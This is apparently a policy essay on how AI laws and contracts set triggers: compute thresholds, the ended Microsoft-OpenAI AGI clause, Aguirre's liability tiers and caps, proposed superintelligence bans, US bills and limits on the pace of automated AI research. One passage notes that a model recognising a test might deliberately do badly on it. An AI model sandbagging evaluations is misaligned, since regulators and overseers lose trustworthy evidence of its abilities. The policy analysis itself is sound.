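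A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the European threshold. Once trained, the model uses about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10¹¹, to produce each token. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning on a problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, and writing 10 million takes about 2 × 10¹⁸.

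A thousandfold increase in reasoning might let a model succeed at a difficult task it would otherwise fail, yet the longer attempt uses only about one 4.5-millionth as much computation as training did. Even if this computation were counted, it would take half a million such attempts to bring the total up to 10²⁵. Raising or lowering the threshold would not solve this problem, because the extra reasoning that improved the model's ability barely changes the total.

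Better supporting software can have the same effect, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The company that deploys a model may choose both the software and how long the model reasons. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A change that used little computation but greatly increased the model's ability would fall well below that threshold.

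### What can be known in advance

The best argument for a computation threshold is that a developer can know before training begins whether its model will cross it. The developer has to reserve chips and estimate costs in advance, so it can also prepare safety tests, hire reviewers and notify a regulator. If the duty began only when tests revealed a dangerous ability, the developer would already have the dangerous model, because a model cannot be tested before it exists.

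The Hugging Face breach strengthens this defence. OpenAI's monitoring was off because it had misjudged the model's ability, but it would have known how much computation the model had used. A duty to monitor every run above a certain size would not have depended on anyone's guess about ability. Computation is also harder to disguise than test performance. Large runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, while a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it.

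Using training compute as a proxy also spares most developers extensive testing. A university group that trains a small model with 10²¹ operations uses one ten-thousandth of the European threshold of 10²⁵, and it doesn't need an expert panel to confirm that.

These advantages support using training computation to decide who must test and report, which is largely how the European and Californian laws use it. They are a much weaker reason for using computation alone to choose a model's safeguards, because two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. Regulators need capability tests to choose safeguards, even though the results can be uncertain, as they were for Anthropic with Opus 4.

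Legislators must also expect to revise the thresholds. The Commission can amend the European threshold as technology changes. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. At the current pace of progress, even a one-year delay can leave a threshold covering a different set of models than before.

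## Contracts and proposals that single out AGI and superintelligence

Until April 2026, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI had terms that depended on whether AGI had been reached. The main laws and company policies have no such terms. Some proposals would impose heavier liability starting at AGI, or would ban superintelligence. Others would limit how fast developers can improve their systems, which does not require anyone to identify when AGI or superintelligence arrives.

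### A contract that depended on AGI

When OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, it said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computation. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The rights would have ended all at once, even if the technology had improved gradually.

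The companies therefore needed a way to tell when OpenAI had achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work but gives no way to measure it. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement defined AGI by profits instead. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Even with a precise figure, the companies could have disagreed about whether OpenAI had reached AGI, because the test depended on a forecast of what its systems could earn.

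In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). The new terms also made fewer rights depend on AGI. For example, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even those built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

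In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later they amended their agreement again, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both concluded that this wording ended the AGI clause.

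| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended immediately |
| Microsoft's use of models and products | Through 2032 | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Large payments could have depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft received 20% of OpenAI's product sales, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). If those sales were $50 billion a year, verifying AGI one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to argue for an early date and Microsoft for a late one, even if both agreed on every test result.

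The clause ended five months before OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought AGI had arrived. If the October 2025 terms had still applied, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have sent the question to the panel. The panel would have had to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, which was far stronger at mathematics than at freelance work, was AGI.

The companies had commercial reasons to renegotiate besides the difficulty of defining AGI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in return stopped paying OpenAI a share of its sales of them. OpenAI had already agreed to distribute one of its platforms through Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Foley notes that Microsoft had hinted at disputing that deal. The amendment suggests that both companies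 preferred fixed dates to an AGI trigger as part of a larger bargain. It does not show that the panel would have failed, since the panel never had to rule.

Fixed dates also bring abrupt changes. OpenAI will owe Microsoft a share of sales made through the end of 2030, unless it reaches the cap sooner, and nothing on later sales. But both companies can plan for the change. Legislators can't simply copy this approach for safety duties, because a duty set to begin in 2030 would begin then even if AI systems were still harmless or had already been dangerous for years.

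### Liability where three properties meet

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a trigger that regulators could assess in parts. It defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is highly autonomous if it can carry out long, complex tasks without much human oversight, and highly general if it can do a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. It is highly intelligent if it performs as well as human experts.

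The law would treat building or running a system with all three properties as abnormally dangerous, much as it treats transporting explosives. Liability would be strict. It would also be joint and several, so victims could recover the whole loss from any of the responsible companies. Suppose a system causes $100 million of damage, for which its developer is 60% responsible and the company hosting it 40%. If the host is bankrupt, the developer would have to pay the full $100 million instead of $60 million.

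Executives and directors would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. Aguirre thinks this is necessary because lawsuits take years and usually end in payments too small to worry large AI companies. Judges could also order a developer to stop training or running a system that endangered the public.

If a system lacked one of the three properties, its developer could return to ordinary fault-based liability by submitting a safety case to an agency or accredited auditor. The developer could also qualify by showing that the system was safe and controllable, or that it used at most a tenth of the computation the plan allows.

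Suppose a system causes $50 million of harm a year, and its developer's negligence accounts for $10 million of that. The developer would pay $10 million under fault-based liability and $50 million under strict liability. If the system was already general and expert, a slight increase in autonomy could move it from the first rule to the second and raise the developer's payments fivefold. Under either rule, payments would rise smoothly with the amount of harm.

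Aguirre's licensing rules have more levels. An appendix sorts systems into five risk tiers, separate from the three tiers of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence.

| Risk tier | System | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use, and may include a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with the national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
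| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees limited risk, plus features such as a permanent off switch |
| RT-4 | Exceeds either computation cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A self-driving car is strongly autonomous but not general, so Aguirre would leave it under existing vehicle rules and fault-based liability. It would be in risk tier RT-1 if it drove worse than an expert and in RT-2 if it drove as well as one, so an improvement that made the car safer could bring new duties to register it and have it audited.

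Aguirre rates GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in risk tier RT-1. A chatbot with expert ability in many fields would be in RT-2 if it only answered questions. But a system also counts as strongly autonomous if someone can easily make it act by itself. If adding ordinary software turned the chatbot into an agent that could browse the internet and write files for hours, it would belong in RT-3. A developer therefore could not avoid the higher tier just by selling the model as a chatbot.

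An autonomous research agent that could plan and run experiments in many fields would be in RT-3, or RT-4 if it exceeded a cap. If it could do only AI research, it would count as narrow and fall into RT-2, with fault-based liability. Yet this narrow agent could contribute more to runaway growth than a general office assistant in RT-3. Aguirre partly anticipates this problem by suggesting that some especially risky systems, such as one with expert knowledge of virology, should go in a higher risk tier even if they are narrow and passive.

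All three properties come in degrees, but the scheme records each only as strong or weak. It is also unclear where the last step falls, because Aguirre's summary describes full AGI as matching or exceeding "top human capability", while the appendix requires only human-expert level. The leading systems of late 2026 are more likely to meet the second standard than the first, so whether their developers already faced strict liability could depend on which standard applies.

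Developers would have a strong incentive to stay just short of RT-3. This is partly the aim, though it would be a weakness in most thresholds, because Aguirre wants companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties. A research assistant that can't act alone leaves people with more control than an equally capable agent does. But, as Aguirre acknowledges, a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous.

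### What the computation caps would allow

The caps are the most abrupt part of Aguirre's plan. No system could use more than 10²⁷ operations in total or run at more than 10²⁰ operations a second, unless governments changed the limits. No model trained by March 2025 had reached the total cap. That cap includes the computation used for any larger model that helped to train the system, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training a huge model and transferring its abilities to a small one.

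The cap on speed is high. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so under the cap it could produce up to 500 million tokens a second, enough for ten million copies writing 50 tokens a second each. Genewein and colleagues think millions of copies working together could amount to a superintelligence, so the cap might not prevent one if each copy were capable enough.

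Better algorithms would also weaken the total cap. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If general systems improved at the same rate, 10²⁷ operations in December 2026 would achieve about as much as 5 × 10²⁷ would have in March 2025. To remain equally strict, the cap would have to fall to about 2 × 10²⁶. Aguirre accepts that the cap may need lowering and that computation might eventually become a poor guide to risk.

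### Prohibiting superintelligence

Other proposals would ban superintelligence by name. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre co-founded, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that this would be safe and controllable.

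A treaty has to specify how to recognise superintelligence, which a public statement can leave open. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Many existing models exceed this limit, which is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for extra duties. The draft sets the limit far below superintelligence so that developers stop well before they reach it.

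Aguirre would reach an international ban in stages. The US government would first ask companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ operations, and within about a year would require them to register runs above 10²⁵. Large clusters of AI chips would need regular permission from a remote controller to keep working. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then create an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency and its member countries would agree on caps that have legal force in those countries, and the agency could later raise or lower them. Aguirre considers this enforceable because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

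Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and AI offers great benefits. He also believes that developers can build it safely. A ban would hurt Anthropic's business, but the concern about rival states still deserves an answer. It is a strong objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to an agreement that inspectors could verify.

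The objection about lost benefits depends on what a ban would cover. Aguirre would still allow powerful tools, and expects them to provide most of what people want from AI. Aguirre concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which is "a real cost", but argues that people can lift a ban later and may be unable to undo the creation of a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive if the danger is as serious as Aguirre thinks, but less so if careful developers will make the risk very small, as Amodei expects.

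Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have to explain how anyone would know it was near. Under Genewein and colleagues' definition, it must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a problem for ten years. Nobody could run that test without first building the system, and if the system passed, the ban would already have failed. Forecasts can't settle the question either, because well-informed researchers disagree about the timing by more than a decade.

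A workable ban therefore has to stop something that people can observe earlier, such as large training runs or fully automated AI research. Any such proxy will be wrong in some cases. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would prohibit many systems that could never have become superintelligent, while a limit of 10²⁷ might miss an efficient system that could. This uncertainty favors a low limit if a late ban would be catastrophic, and a high one if the main danger is losing useful technology. It doesn't by itself show that a ban is unworkable.

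### Three proposals in Congress

Members of the US Congress have proposed more immediate controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

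| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main control | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Developers need approval before releasing a model | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release |

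These bills target frontier models, whether or not anyone considers them AGI. The original FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, varied its requirements with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It also defined catastrophic risk by its effects, covering foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A modest system connected to a power grid could pose such a risk, while a far more capable one might not if its developer kept it isolated.

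The MONITOR Act would tie its requirements to a model's release. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before a company used a model internally. A rule that covered only public release would come too late if the most consequential use of a new model is to help its developer build the next one.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Unlike Aguirre's plan, the act would not require a system to be autonomous, general and expert before its developer could be liable. A developer's liability would increase with the harm its models caused and would not jump when a model became an AGI. The act would also add civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the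 Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs.

### Limits on the speed of progress

The SAFE AI Act differs most from the other two bills in regulating how fast systems improve as well as how they behave. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

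The idea gained support in July 2026, when more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Amodei opposes a pause but wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement.

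A speed limit gives people more time without requiring them to agree on where AGI begins. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons would grow eightfold in 10.8 months. If regulators allowed only one doubling every six months, the same growth would take 18 months. A safeguard that took 15 months to prepare would then be ready three months before that growth was complete, instead of about four months after. But a developer that obeyed the limit could still reach superintelligence, so the limit would have to work alongside rules about what systems at each level may do.

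Enforcing a limit on growth would be harder than enforcing a single threshold, because a growth rate requires at least two measurements, each with its own error. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, for example, were too imprecise to show whether Anthropic had broken a limit of one doubling every six months. A developer might also stay within the limit while improving abilities the test did not cover.

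Limits on inputs, such as training computation, would be easier to check but less effective. If the government let developers at most double their training computation each year, and algorithms became three times as efficient over the same period, effective computation would grow sixfold. If automated research made algorithms nine times as efficient instead, effective computation would grow 18-fold without any developer breaking the rule. The power to require human oversight of research could therefore matter more than a limit on computation.

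Congress could also start by collecting better evidence. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a separate proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which CAISI would track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The measures described would not slow AI development, but they could warn regulators earlier and help them decide what to measure when setting a speed limit.

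SB 27, a Californian bill introduced in December 2026, would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). From April 2027, it would cap the share of their computation that they could spend on frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to help with that research. The bill does not yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

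The waiting period would slow the feedback that could cause an intelligence explosion, in which each AI model helps to build the next. If the wait were three months, this could happen at most about four times a year, even if the research itself took no time. In growth models of runaway improvement, by contrast, the time between doublings can shrink towards zero. The waiting period would not limit the size of each improvement.

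Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but they worry that it exempts models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. They think a new model just below that threshold could already outperform the older, larger ones that developers would be allowed to use. This assumes very fast progress. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, 10²⁵ operations would achieve what about 1.7 × 10²⁵ did six months earlier. To match a model trained back then with 10²⁶, developers would need a tenfold gain in those six months, or some other advantage. The exemption is a bigger weakness if research has already accelerated sharply, which is when the waiting period would be most needed.

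The timetable may be a more immediate problem for all such limits. Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers almost at once, but that most other measures would not begin for 18 months. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow 32-fold during that delay. SB 27 would start sooner, but independent checks on how companies divided their computation would not begin until October 2028, so regulators would have to rely largely on the companies' own figures for the first 18 months.
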